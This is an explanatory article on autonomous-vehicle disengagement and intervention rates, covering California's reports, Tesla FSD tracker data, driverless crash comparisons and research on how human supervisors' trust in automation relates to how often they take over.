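Differences between drivers are harder to check, because the form for California DMV's old *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* identified the vehicle but not the driver. Research data suggest that a few drivers can account for a large share of takeovers. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of takeovers in everyday driving, removing the five drivers with the most events cut the main sample from 308 to 233 takeovers. Those five may have driven more, but their 75 takeovers are still not 75 independent pieces of evidence, so the study calculates its uncertainty by driver.

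Clustering of any kind usually makes the exact Poisson interval too narrow. The *quasi-Poisson* model, one of the methods Pan and colleagues use, is a simple correction. It estimates the ratio of the counts' actual variance to the variance the Poisson model predicts, and widens the interval by the square root of that ratio. If the variance of Waymo's 2025 counts were four times the Poisson value, the interval of 16,600 to 22,400 miles would become roughly 14,300 to 25,900. An analyst with fuller logs can do better by adding software version, road type and driver to the model as explanatory variables and estimating how much each one changes the rate.

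### Mapping where interventions happen

At UC San Diego, one safety driver performed every intervention, so differences between drivers could not have affected the results. The mean distance between interventions still fell from 414 metres in the summer to 283 in the fall. Paz and colleagues attribute the drop to heavier traffic and more students on foot as the new term began. The routes also differed, with walkways, alleys and other stretches without marked lanes making up 22% of the round trip to one college and 58% of the trip to the other.

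To show such differences, the team drew *intervention maps*. They divided the campus into a grid, counted the disengagements in each cell, divided every count by the highest one and coloured the cells on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest counts were around intersections, construction sites and places where the vehicle mixed with pedestrians. One such place was a walkway where metal bollards left the vehicle about 11 centimetres of clearance on each side, and the safety driver often had to steer through by hand. Moving those bollards would have lengthened the mean distance between interventions even if the software and the driver's opinion of it had stayed the same.

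The maps divide each cell's count by the highest count, which makes the colours easy to read but does not adjust for how often the vehicle passed through each cell. A stretch shared by both routes can therefore look worse than one the vehicle seldom used. Dividing each cell's count by the number of passes through it would give a rate for each cell.

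## How developers and regulators use the rates

Developers use individual takeovers to find faults in a car, and the takeover rate to check whether the car is improving. Outsiders usually see little beyond the rate, which journalists and investors have used to rank companies and guess how soon each could operate without a safety driver.

### From a takeover to a software release

Engineers need a detailed record of a disengagement to find out what went wrong, and the descriptions that companies sent to California rarely had enough detail. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 disengagement reports for 2023, because companies generally filled in their own templates. One template gives the cause as "object, lane detection or other issue". Ward attributed 1,926 of the events to incorrect predictions that led the car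 to plan its movements badly. A company can use a category like that to decide which team should look at the problem, but not to work out what to repair. Ward also cites researchers who tried to rebuild the reported events as virtual tests and found that many reports contained too little information, so developers need their own recordings to make repairs.

Engineers then triage the events by deciding which matter most. Waymo replays takeovers in simulation to see what the car would have done. Brad Templeton, in the blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), lists the possible findings. The driver may have been overcautious, or another road user may have caused the trouble. The car may have been unable to decide what to do and held up traffic without endangering anyone. It may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that happened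 to threaten nobody, such as drifting out of its lane on an empty road. The worst finding is a collision, which could range from a light touch to a fatal crash. A car that would have waited behind a van indefinitely is a less urgent problem than one that would have clipped it, even if the driver's log entry is the same.

Developers also need to triage the disengagements that the software initiates. Templeton explains that the software constantly checks itself and can usually handle a failed check safely. During testing, developers have the car hand over control anyway, then work out the cause and how serious the problem would have been.

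After engineers change the code or retrain the system, they run *regression tests* to check that the fix works and has not broken anything else. Simulation lets them do this on a large scale. According to Claims Journal, the self-driving company Aurora was running more than 750,000 simulated tests a day by early 2020, while moving away from collecting data on public roads. Waymo reported more than 7 billion simulated miles by the end of 2018, along with 10 million on real roads. It also wrote that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing", because each one means finding and solving a problem. At this stage, a month without takeovers may only mean that the test routes were too easy.

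Developers can run similar tests on real roads. Tesla published *Article 39* as evidence to support its request for exemptions from European rules. It describes tests of the company's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, on fixed routes in six cities. Trained safety drivers repeated each route many times between June and November 2025. Every junction, crosswalk or roundabout was a separate test, and the car failed if the driver judged a takeover necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

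The car passed 99% of the 233,021 tests. It failed the other 2,267, or nearly four per drive over 611 drives of about an hour each. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, since one takeover at a junction with a crosswalk could fail two tests, but Tesla also left out any takeover outside the listed scenarios. The breakdown by scenario is more useful to an engineer than either total, because it shows that the car passed 99.96% of the tests at bus stops but only 93% at stop signs.

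Fixed routes are good for comparing software versions because the car meets the same junctions each time. But Tesla published one set of results for the whole period, even though its European test fleet moved from version 13 to version 14 around October. The results also depend on how Tesla instructs its drivers. The company says it trains its European test operators to use the system "with as little human input as possible", whereas Templeton describes safety drivers who learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. The same car would probably fail more tests with the drivers Templeton describes.

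The most consequential decision is whether to remove the safety driver. According to Electrek, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's FSD programme, said that critical interventions must become as rare as collisions are for human drivers before Tesla removes the driver. Electrek put that rate at one every 700,000 miles. This is a demanding standard, because many critical interventions would not have ended in a collision. But the measured rate depends on supervisors noticing and reporting the car's errors, so complacent supervisors could bring it closer to the threshold.

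Outsiders could not have told from Waymo's published rate that its cars were ready. By early 2019 the company had authorised limited driverless operation around Phoenix, and its latest California figure was one disengagement every 11,017 miles. Templeton believed its rate of *necessary* interventions was far lower, but Waymo had not published that rate for a long time. Waymo said it relied on many kinds of evidence besides disengagements.

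### A ranking and a progress curve

Even so, companies and the press treated the annual figures as a measure of progress. Waymo's average distance between disengagements almost doubled from 2017 to 2018, while its test mileage in California more than tripled. Waymo concluded that its cars were "getting better at recognizing and handling a wide variety of driving situations". Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in average distance, since Waymo had about 63 disengagements in 2017 and more than 100 in 2018.

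| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 | not listed |
| 2018 | 11,017 | about 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |

The Cruise figure for 2018 is calculated from the 134% increase that Claims Journal gives for 2019. The 2020 figures come from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021), which ranks 29 companies by miles per disengagement. Waymo came first, Cruise second and the Chinese company AutoX "a distant third" with 20,367 miles.

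The counts were too small to rank the three companies. Waymo had 21 disengagements and Cruise had 27, which gives exact 95% intervals of about 19,600 to 48,400 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 19,600 to 43,300 for Cruise. AutoX had only two disengagements, and its interval runs from about 5,600 to 168,000. On these figures alone, any of the three could have had the lowest underlying rate. The upward trend in miles per disengagement at Waymo and Cruise is too large to be due to chance, but Waymo's average was lower in 2023 and 2025 than in 2020. By 2023, much of Waymo's driving no longer involved a safety driver.

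### The dispute over their value

Waymo and Cruise, the two leading companies, were also among the ranking's most prominent critics. In February 2020, when California released the 2019 figures, Waymo said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities and could not distinguish that system from those of its competitors. Kyle Vogt of Cruise had written in January that it was "a myth" that disengagements meaningfully indicate whether a car is ready for commercial service. He suggested that regulators and companies could learn more by reviewing large amounts of raw video.

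Part of their case was that companies test in different places. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also used suburbs or freeways. There is no simple way to adjust for this. Claims Journal reported that people intervene less often on highways, but Ward cites a study of California's reports up to 2018 in which the automation was less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. Developers also look for harder roads as their cars improve. Waymo said in its post on the 2018 figures that it seeks out challenging places, so progress can make its rate worse.

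Companies also differed in what they reported. According to Templeton, Apple logged every disengagement for the first half of one reporting year, including those caused by ordinary software warnings, then switched to logging only significant ones, and its numbers immediately became much better. Its average rose from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, and the change in counting probably explains much of that. In the 2020 ranking, Waymo's average is more than 12,000 times Toyota's 2.37 miles. Driving ability probably doesn't account for most of a difference that large.

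The critics' most serious objection is that publishing the disengagement rate may change how people test. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that judging companies by disengagements creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure and hesitate to switch the automation on. A company can lower its rate by having its drivers steer through difficult junctions by hand, or by adding miles on easy roads. A driver can lower it by waiting to see whether the car will brake instead of taking over. Only waiting puts people in immediate danger, but all three practices deprive engineers of failures they need to study. Urmson did not give evidence that any particular company had manipulated its figures.

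Defenders of the reports could point out that the American public had no other standardised measure. Jim McPherson, an autonomous-vehicle lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement. Ward's 312 descriptions support him. Companies that complained about missing context could have provided it on the official form, but they often pasted in the same sentence. Companies also used the numbers when it suited them. A year after Vogt's criticism, Cruise announced that it had gone more than 60,000 miles between reportable disengagements in the second half of 2020.

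Disengagement rates are a poor basis for ranking companies, because outsiders could not correct for differences in roads and reporting practices. Comparing a company with its own past is more defensible. If the routes, the reporting rule and the instructions to drivers stay the same, a large fall in takeovers is evidence of improvement, although the drivers may also have come to trust the system more. Those conditions did not stay constant across California's reports, which the state stopped requiring in 2026. Incentives are a concern even when a trend is well controlled, and the concern grows as managers or investors attach more importance to the rate.

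### "Critical" interventions in cars that people own

California's reports never covered Tesla's FSD because companies did not have to report on systems below Level 3. Tesla tracks the distance between disengagements in its customers' cars, but *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has refused to share the data, and that the best public substitute is a volunteer project run by Elias Martinez, an early tester of the software.

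Volunteers for the FSD Community Tracker record problems on the car's screen as they drive, and the project recognises its top contributors each week. The tracker defines a disengagement as critical if it involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or being on the wrong side of the road. Disengagements for choosing the wrong lane, difficulty merging or courtesy to another driver are non-critical.

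The definition also includes any "unsafe action", which leaves much to the driver's judgement. If FSD approaches the double-parked van a little fast, a cautious owner may brake and record a critical disengagement. An owner who expects the car to slow down may do nothing, and if the car stops in time, there is nothing to record. The second owner's data will show a longer average distance between critical disengagements, even though the car drove the same way.

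In July 2025, Hetzner reported about 340 miles between critical disengagements for version 13.2.9. Roth's blog post analysing the project's data, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, reports that the average for version 14 was about 1,950 miles by June 2026. The improvement is probably real, because it is large and the volunteers used the same definitions, but its size is uncertain. Tesla had promised that version 13 would increase the distance between necessary interventions five- or sixfold over version 12.5. Electrek found an increase of about 2.7-fold in the volunteers' data, from 183 miles to 489.

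Such figures depend heavily on the type of road. Fortune (2025) reported that the average fell to 40 miles when Martinez restricted the data to city driving, though the city average had previously been 21. An overall figure can therefore improve because volunteers take more highway trips.

Early results for a new version are particularly unreliable. Version 14.1 briefly appeared to average 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, then the figure for version 14.2 fell so far that some people called it a collapse. Roth attributes the peak to a small number of unusually clean drives by people with early access. Tesla gave version 14.2 to a much wider group, but Roth rejects the explanation that inexperienced users caused the drop by taking over more often, because excluding volunteers with under 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a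 percentage point.

That test can make a large difference between groups look small. If 99.5% of drives in one group and 99% in another have no critical disengagement, the gap is only half a percentage point, but the second group has critical disengagements at twice the rate. Roth also compared volunteers' results on versions 13 and 14 and found a slight improvement on average, but only 17 people had usable data for both. The early peak was almost certainly too high, while the effect of the new users is still unclear.

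In September 2026, *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reported a much longer run by one owner. The owner was already known for long-distance trips in his Model 3, which suggests a lot of highway driving. He also made the news because of the run, so his experience is weak evidence of a typical owner's. If critical disengagements occurred at random every 1,950 miles on average, about one owner in 28,000 would drive 20,000 miles without one. According to Roth, about 1.5 million cars in North America have Tesla's newer hardware. If all of them had driven that far, around 50 would have had such a run by chance. A run without any intervention is rarer, but owners who want a record have a reason to avoid intervening.

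Tesla now shows such a record to its customers. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* describes an update that shows owners how many miles the car has driven since they last intervened. A driver with 3,000 miles on the counter has a small reason to hesitate before braking. It is unclear whether this changes anyone's behaviour, but the counter rewards owners for going without intervening, which is what Urmson worried about in test drivers.

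Tesla uses its private disengagement data in public arguments. In its European submission, Tesla says that FSD's collision rates have fallen while owners have driven more miles and disengaged less often, and concludes that the system is safer and drivers are more comfortable with it. Including collisions makes this argument stronger than one based on disengagements alone, because collisions should rise if drivers are disengaging less only out of complacency. But the submission refers readers to its fourth study for the disengagement rates, and that study is about driver fatigue and contains no disengagement rates. The collision data are also mixed. From 2024 to 2025, the rate of major collisions fell clearly on busy urban streets. It also fell on other non-highway roads and rose on highways, but those changes were small enough to be due to chance.

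### Crash rates when nobody can take over

Once a car has no safety driver on board, there are no driver takeovers to count, and crash rates become the main public evidence. Crash rates measure harm directly, which avoids the question of whether a driver was right to intervene, but they still depend on decisions about which events and miles to include.

Crash rates for supervised cars measure the car and its supervisor together. In its submission, Tesla reported 0.12 major collisions per million highway miles with FSD on in 2025, compared with 0.21 for people driving newer Teslas themselves. The FSD figure leaves out crashes that the supervisor prevented. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, time of day or traffic density, all of which can affect where owners choose to use the system. It counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before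 impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over during those seconds.

The comparison with the average American driver involves more assumptions. Tesla divides national mileage by a government estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes in which a car needed towing. The government data do not separate highways from other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla estimates the split from crashes in its own manually driven cars. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that miles per collision are now falling, and notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. That shift to harder driving could cause the decline without any change in the software, just as it could with disengagements.

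For driverless cars, a short record can look more impressive than it is. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's July claim. Human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, by Templeton's estimate, so an average driver would have a nearly even chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

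Waymo has driven far enough for a more informative comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The July study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

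The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to compare. Federal rules require companies to report many minor incidents that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Of all the Level 4 crashes they examined, including those with someone at the wheel, only 22% were definitely or possibly reportable.

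This requires a judgement much like deciding whether safety required a takeover, and stricter coders would have produced a different percentage. The study may also understate Waymo's advantage, because its figure for human drivers includes only crashes that the police recorded, while its Waymo figure includes crashes that somebody should have reported, whether or not anyone did. Tesla's account of its own method cites a federal estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

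Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because researchers cannot keep reading every description as driverless fleets grow. They want better national data on crashes and miles driven. Some of the mileage data in their study came from Waymo itself.

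## What an intervention rate can and cannot say about trust

Every situation a supervised car gets into falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it needed an intervention and whether the supervisor made one.

| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention needed** | Caught: the driver brakes and the car stops short of the van | Missed: the car hits the van |
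| **Intervention not needed** | Unneeded: the driver brakes when the car was about to stop anyway | Rightly left alone: the car goes round the van by itself |

An intervention log adds together the two groups on the left and leaves out the two on the right.

### Two fleets with the same rate

The observed intervention rate is

r = λh + f

where λ (lambda) is the rate of situations that need an intervention, *h* is the share of them that the supervisor catches in time, and *f* is the rate of unneeded interventions. A takeover that comes too late counts as missed, so the analyst should remove such entries from the log before calculating *r*.

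The car and the roads largely determine λ, while *h* and *f* also depend on the supervisor. The intervention rate alone is not enough to calculate all three. The two invented fleets below have the same intervention rate, with all rates per 10,000 miles.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Situations needing an intervention (λ) | 1 | 9 |
| Share caught (*h*) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Unneeded interventions (*f*) | 4 | 0 |
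| Observed interventions (*r*) | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Mean miles between interventions | 2,020 | 2,020 |
| Missed interventions, λ(1 − *h*) | 0.05 | 4.05 |

Fleet B misses 81 times as many needed interventions as Fleet A, about one every 2,500 miles compared with one every 200,000. Fleet A's car is good, and its drivers take over unnecessarily four times for each time they prevent harm. Fleet B's car is poor, and its drivers overlook nearly half of its serious errors. Fleet B would soon attract attention if every miss ended in a reported crash, but some misses cause only slight harm, and a cyclist who swerves into the kerb to avoid the car may never tell the company.

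Collecting more miles does not help. It narrows the statistical interval around 4.95, but both fleets still fit the figure exactly.

Sorting takeovers into needed and unneeded ones helps more, but it leaves open the most important question, which is how many needed takeovers the drivers missed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in guidance on safety arguments written for Britain's defence research laboratory, report that Waymo's simulations found about one in five manual disengagements would otherwise have ended in a collision. If that share held in a fleet with 4.95 interventions per 10,000 miles, about 0.99 would be needed and 3.96 unneeded. But those 0.99 could be 95% of 1.04 situations that needed a takeover, or 50% of 1.98. Drivers would miss 19 times as many in the second case, yet the recorded takeovers would be the same.

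### When a supervisor should step in

Supervisors have to decide before they know whether an intervention is needed. What they have at that moment is a belief about how likely the system is to fail if they leave it alone. Call that believed chance *p*, the cost of intervening *c*, and the loss from a failure *L*. If stepping in reliably prevents the failure, intervening costs *c*, while leaving the system in control costs *pL* on average. The supervisor should therefore intervene when

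p > c / L

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same expected-value reasoning to the design question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The answer depends on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious those errors are, and how common failures are.

In an experiment reported in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen as fast as they could, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took about seven seconds in heavy armour, which was safe, and three in light armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds recovering. Heavy armour therefore took four seconds longer but could save 20, so a participant advised to wear light armour should have overruled the robot if the chance of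 gunmen seemed higher than 4/20, or 20%. Someone who thought the robot's all-clear was wrong 15% of the time should have accepted it. If recovery had taken 100 seconds, the threshold would have been 4%, and the same person should have overruled the robot even though their opinion of it hadn't changed.

The stakes on a road are more lopsided. Suppose that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as the delay and lost test data from braking for the double-parked van. The threshold for braking is then a 0.1% chance of a collision, so a safety driver who is 99.8% sure that the car will cope should still brake. If her estimate is accurate, 499 of every 500 such takeovers will be unneeded. A well-calibrated supervisor will therefore have a high rate of unneeded interventions when failures are rare and severe. The drivers in Fleet A may have the right amount of trust in their car.

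A person over-trusts a system when *p*, their estimate of the chance of failure, is too low for situations of that kind, and under-trusts it when *p* is too high. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) calls the wrong diagnosis over-trust and the resulting wrong action over-reliance.

A driver can misjudge the chance of failure and still make the right decision. Suppose she should take over when that chance exceeds 0.1%. If she believes it is 0.01% when it is really 0.05%, she over-trusts the car by a factor of five but is right to leave it in control. If the real chance is 1%, the same decision is wrong. The log has no entry in either case. Another driver who believes the chance is 5% when it is 1% under-trusts the car but is right to take over. Behaviour shows only whether a driver's belief is above or below the threshold, so most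 errors of trust have no effect on any single decision.

Inagaki describes how experience can lead a driver to over-trust a system. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control every day sees it respond well every time and concludes that it will handle whatever comes next. Then it meets traffic that resembles an earlier situation but differs in an important detail. By contrast, most drivers rarely see automatic emergency braking work, so they have little experience on which to base a belief about it. A driver might still over-trust it after hearing a dealer's description, but Inagaki doubts that this would lead to over-reliance, since the system acts for only a few seconds and the driver could do nothing useful with the attention saved.

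### The same trust with a different threshold

A change in the drawbacks of intervening or the loss from a failure can change how often people take over, even if their opinion of the system stays the same. For example, a safety driver who puts the chance of hitting a van at 0.15% takes over if her threshold for intervening is 0.1%.

Now her manager asks drivers to justify every takeover in writing. If that makes intervening twice as burdensome, the threshold rises to 0.2% and she leaves the car in control. Fear of blame can also lower the threshold. If she expects to lose her job after a collision, a failure may be five times as bad for her. The threshold then falls to 0.02%, and she will take over in many situations that she used to leave to the car. Both changes affect the intervention rate without changing anyone's opinion of the car.

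Self-confidence matters because intervening does not always prevent a collision. If the driver thinks she would succeed with probability *q*, the threshold for taking over becomes *c* / (*qL*). A driver who gives herself an even chance of steering through a narrow gap needs twice as much doubt about the car before taking over as one who is certain she would succeed. An observer could easily mistake her hesitation for trust in the car.

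Workload can reduce interventions in two ways. A supervisor with a second task has to interrupt it to take over, which gives her a reason not to. She may also be too busy to notice the van, and so form no belief about how the car will handle it. Her failure to take over then lowers *h* in the formula, just as it would if she had watched the van and wrongly decided to wait.

### Long gaps and complacency

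When a supervisor goes months without intervening and then misses a failure, people readily call the supervisor complacent. The automation researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes their complaint that the term serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

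They argue that missing a signal does not prove complacency, because a supervisor with several things to watch has to check them in turn, and even the best possible schedule will miss some signals that come and go between checks. To establish complacency, an investigator has to work out how often an ideal supervisor with the same duties would have checked the system, then show that the real one checked it less often.

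For example, suppose a safety driver divides her attention between the road and a screen that displays what the car has detected. When the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the error is visible on the screen for six seconds before it is too late to act. A driver who glances at the screen every six seconds will catch every such error, and one who glances every ten seconds will catch 60%. But while she looks at the screen, she could miss other dangers on the road. If glancing every ten seconds is the best balance, an ideal driver misses 40% of the errors visible only on the screen. Fleet B's drivers, who catch 55% of the situations in which they need to intervene, could be inattentive or doing as well as anyone can with a badly designed display.

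Setting such a standard can overturn a finding. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment showed that participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. The best schedule in the model was also the same however reliable the automation was, which is surprising because reliable equipment would seem to need fewer checks. An "optimal" schedule depends on the penalties the modeller assigns to looking and to missing something.

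The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This fits Moray and Inagaki's view that the workload should be examined before the worker. The finding is less of an excuse for a safety driver whose only duty is to watch the road. She has few competing tasks, so she is expected to pay nearly constant attention, and an investigator with video of her looking at a phone can tell that she didn't without using a model.

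A long gap between interventions is poor evidence of how reliably a supervisor catches failures. Suppose a car needs help once every 100,000 miles on average and its supervisors never intervene without need. If failures follow the Poisson model, a supervisor who catches 95% of them has a 91% chance of going 10,000 miles without intervening, and one who catches only 30% has a 97% chance. An analyst who sees 10,000 miles without an intervention therefore learns almost nothing about which of the two was supervising. Records of where the supervisor looked would be far more useful, provided the analyst has a standard to compare them with.

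Aerossurance also reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed replacing the label with two plainer explanations: either the person did not perceive the risk, or they perceived it correctly and accepted it. In the terms used here, the first is an error in *p* and the second is a high threshold. Better information about the system's limits should help with the first, but it will do little for a driver who knows the limits and has been told to keep takeovers down.

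### When a change in the rate is informative

An analyst who tracks the rate over time faces the same three unknowns. The table shows three different reasons a fleet's mean distance between interventions could rise from 2,020 miles to about 2,780. All rates are per 10,000 miles.

| | λ | *h* | *f* | Observed rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 4.95 | 0.30 |
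| The car makes half as many serious errors | 1.5 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.60 | 0.15 |
| Supervisors catch half as many errors | 3 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 3.60 | 1.65 |
| Supervisors make fewer unneeded interventions | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.30 |

The first change halves the number of misses, and the second makes it more than five times as large.

An analyst inside a company can hold constant most of the factors other than trust that affect the rate. Comparing the same supervisor over time, with the same version of the system and the same mix of routes, gives the best evidence about trust. Suppose engineers freeze the software for a month and a safety driver passes the same loading bay 80 times in similar traffic. She takes over on 12 of the first 40 passes and 3 of the last 40. The drop is unlikely to be chance, and λ should have stayed about the same, so she is relying on the car more at that spot.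 If her instructions and workload have not changed either, the best explanation is that she trusts it more.

A falling intervention rate does not show whether a driver is right to intervene less. She may have learned that the car always stops, or she may have grown used to a risk that has not yet led to a crash. The overall rate can also stay the same while her trust becomes much better calibrated. If she discovers that the car copes with vans but misjudges cyclists, she will take over less often around vans and more often around cyclists, and the two changes may cancel out. Separate rates for each kind of situation would reveal them.

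The analyst can say more if λ is known, as it is in a simulator where the experimenter decides when the automation fails. Rearranging the formula gives

λ − r = missed interventions − unneeded interventions

Fleet A's result is 1 − 4.95 = −3.95, so its drivers make at least 3.95 unneeded interventions per 10,000 miles. Fleet B's is 9 − 4.95 = 4.05, so its drivers miss at least 4.05 needed ones. A result of zero doesn't show that drivers made no errors, because equal numbers of missed and unneeded interventions cancel out. If five situations per 10,000 miles need an intervention and drivers intervene five times, they may have caught all five, or caught half and made 2.5 unneeded interventions.

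### If trust simply is behaviour

Some researchers would reject this argument's distinction between trust and behaviour. Lee and See list some definitions that treat trust as a willingness to act, including the most widely used one when they wrote, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), and others that treat it as the behaviour itself. On the behavioural view, a supervisor who leaves the car in control trusts it, whatever she thinks, so there is no hidden attitude for the intervention rate to misrepresent.

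Measuring trust through behaviour has practical advantages. Researchers can observe whether a supervisor brakes but not what the supervisor believes, and safety depends on the braking. Asking people about their trust also interrupts them. Akash and colleagues wanted a machine to adapt to its user's trust from moment to moment, and judged repeated questionnaires impractical. They instead recorded whether participants accepted the robot's advice and how quickly they responded.

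Lee and See reply that defining trust as behaviour confuses its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation. Under that definition, the safety driver whose manager started asking for written justifications would have come to trust the car more that same day. Researchers would also be unable to ask whether trust causes reliance, because the definition treats them as the same thing.

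Akash and colleagues relied on assumptions to infer trust from behaviour. They treated trust as a hidden state that affected only whether participants accepted the advice, and assumed that workload affected only response time. This let them estimate trust and workload separately and with less data. These assumptions are easier to defend in an experiment with fixed rewards than on a road, where a driver may fail to overrule the car because she is busy.

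Even someone who accepts the behavioural definition has a reason not to equate trust with the intervention rate. If engineers fix a fault overnight, the car gives its supervisor cause to act less often, so λ and the number of takeovers per mile both fall, even though she would respond to any given situation exactly as she did the day before. A company that cares only about behaviour would do better to measure how often its supervisors take over in comparable situations, and to call the result reliance.

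## Experiments that compare interventions with trust

An intervention rate depends on the system, the surroundings and the supervisor's workload as well as on trust. To find out how much trust contributes, researchers measure trust separately, usually by asking supervisors to rate it, and check whether those who report less trust intervene more often. They have done this in simulated factories, with military robots, in railway control rooms and in driving experiments.

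### Manual control in a simulated factory

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators ran a simulated milk-pasteurisation plant. They rated their trust in the automatic controls and could switch to manual control. They mostly used the automation they trusted and worked by hand where they did not, and trust correlated strongly with use. They also watched the automation more closely when they distrusted it.

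Operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one with no effect on the plant's overall performance. An operator could therefore take manual control because of a harmless flaw, and in a log of interventions this would look like a machine failure.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one attempt to replicate the study, from 2021, and marks it as failed. The two studies differed mainly on what trust consists of. The undergraduates in the replication based their overall trust more on how dependable the plant seemed than on faith in it. They also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators. Neither result contradicts the link between trust and use, but the amount of manual control seen in one laboratory may differ in another.

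*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a similar plant in which Lee also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. A 1994 article by Lee and Moray with the same title reported that people generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not. So an operator who rates a pump's controller at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 9 will tend to run the pump by hand. She will tend to intervene more than an operator who trusts the controller less, rating it at 5, but rates his own skill at only 3.

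Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, report that participants in the pasteurisation experiments turned to unreliable automation during faults, when they could no longer manage the plant by hand. They point out that laboratory studies typically use novices, who can only switch the automation on or off. A safety driver who brakes for two seconds and then re-engages the automation is making a much smaller decision than a participant in these studies who switches it off.

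### Overrides and expected loss

A plain count of overrides takes no account of how good the machine is. Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, tried to correct this for people supervising an armed unmanned ground vehicle in a military simulation. Their *relative expected loss* is

relative expected loss = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) / K

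where *P* is the chance that the vehicle fails on a given trial if the operator leaves it alone, *C* is the cost of that failure, *n* is the number of trials and *K* is the number of times the operator overrides the vehicle.

Suppose each failure costs 60 seconds and a poor vehicle fails 30% of the time. Over ten trials, the expected loss is 180 seconds. An operator who overrides the vehicle three times scores 60, and one who overrides it 18 times scores 10. A high score means the operator tolerates a lot of expected loss for each override, which suggests over-trust, while a low score suggests under-trust. With a better vehicle that fails 5% of the time, the expected loss is 30 seconds, so three overrides give a score of 10.

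The formula does not specify which score is right, so Freedy and colleagues propose having an expert operate the system and measuring how far each trainee's results are from the expert's. The analyst also has to know *P*, which is easy in a simulation where the experimenter sets the vehicle's competence but hard on a road. The score is undefined for an operator who never overrides, because *K* is then zero, even though never overriding a poor vehicle is the clearest case of over-trust.

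There is little evidence for the score. Freedy and colleagues tried it on one person, plotted expected loss against overrides for each trial, and saw three clusters, which they labelled over-trust, under-trust and proper trust. They did no statistical analysis. They write that they calculated the expected loss on the horizontal axis with the formula above, which already divides by the number of overrides. If so, a trial with few overrides would move towards the over-trust corner partly because dividing by a smaller number gives a larger expected loss.

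Their experiment with 12 young adults is more informative. Each completed 15 missions, five at each of three levels of vehicle competence, and rated their trust in the vehicle after every mission. The instructions were to override the vehicle only when doing so would shorten the mission. Over five missions with the least competent vehicle, average trust rose from 58 to 78, while trust in the other two stayed near 85 and 90. Missions with the least competent vehicle also became faster, apparently because operators learned to move it closer to its targets. Operators seem to have trusted it more once they knew how to make up for its faults, so trust could rise without a drop in intervention.

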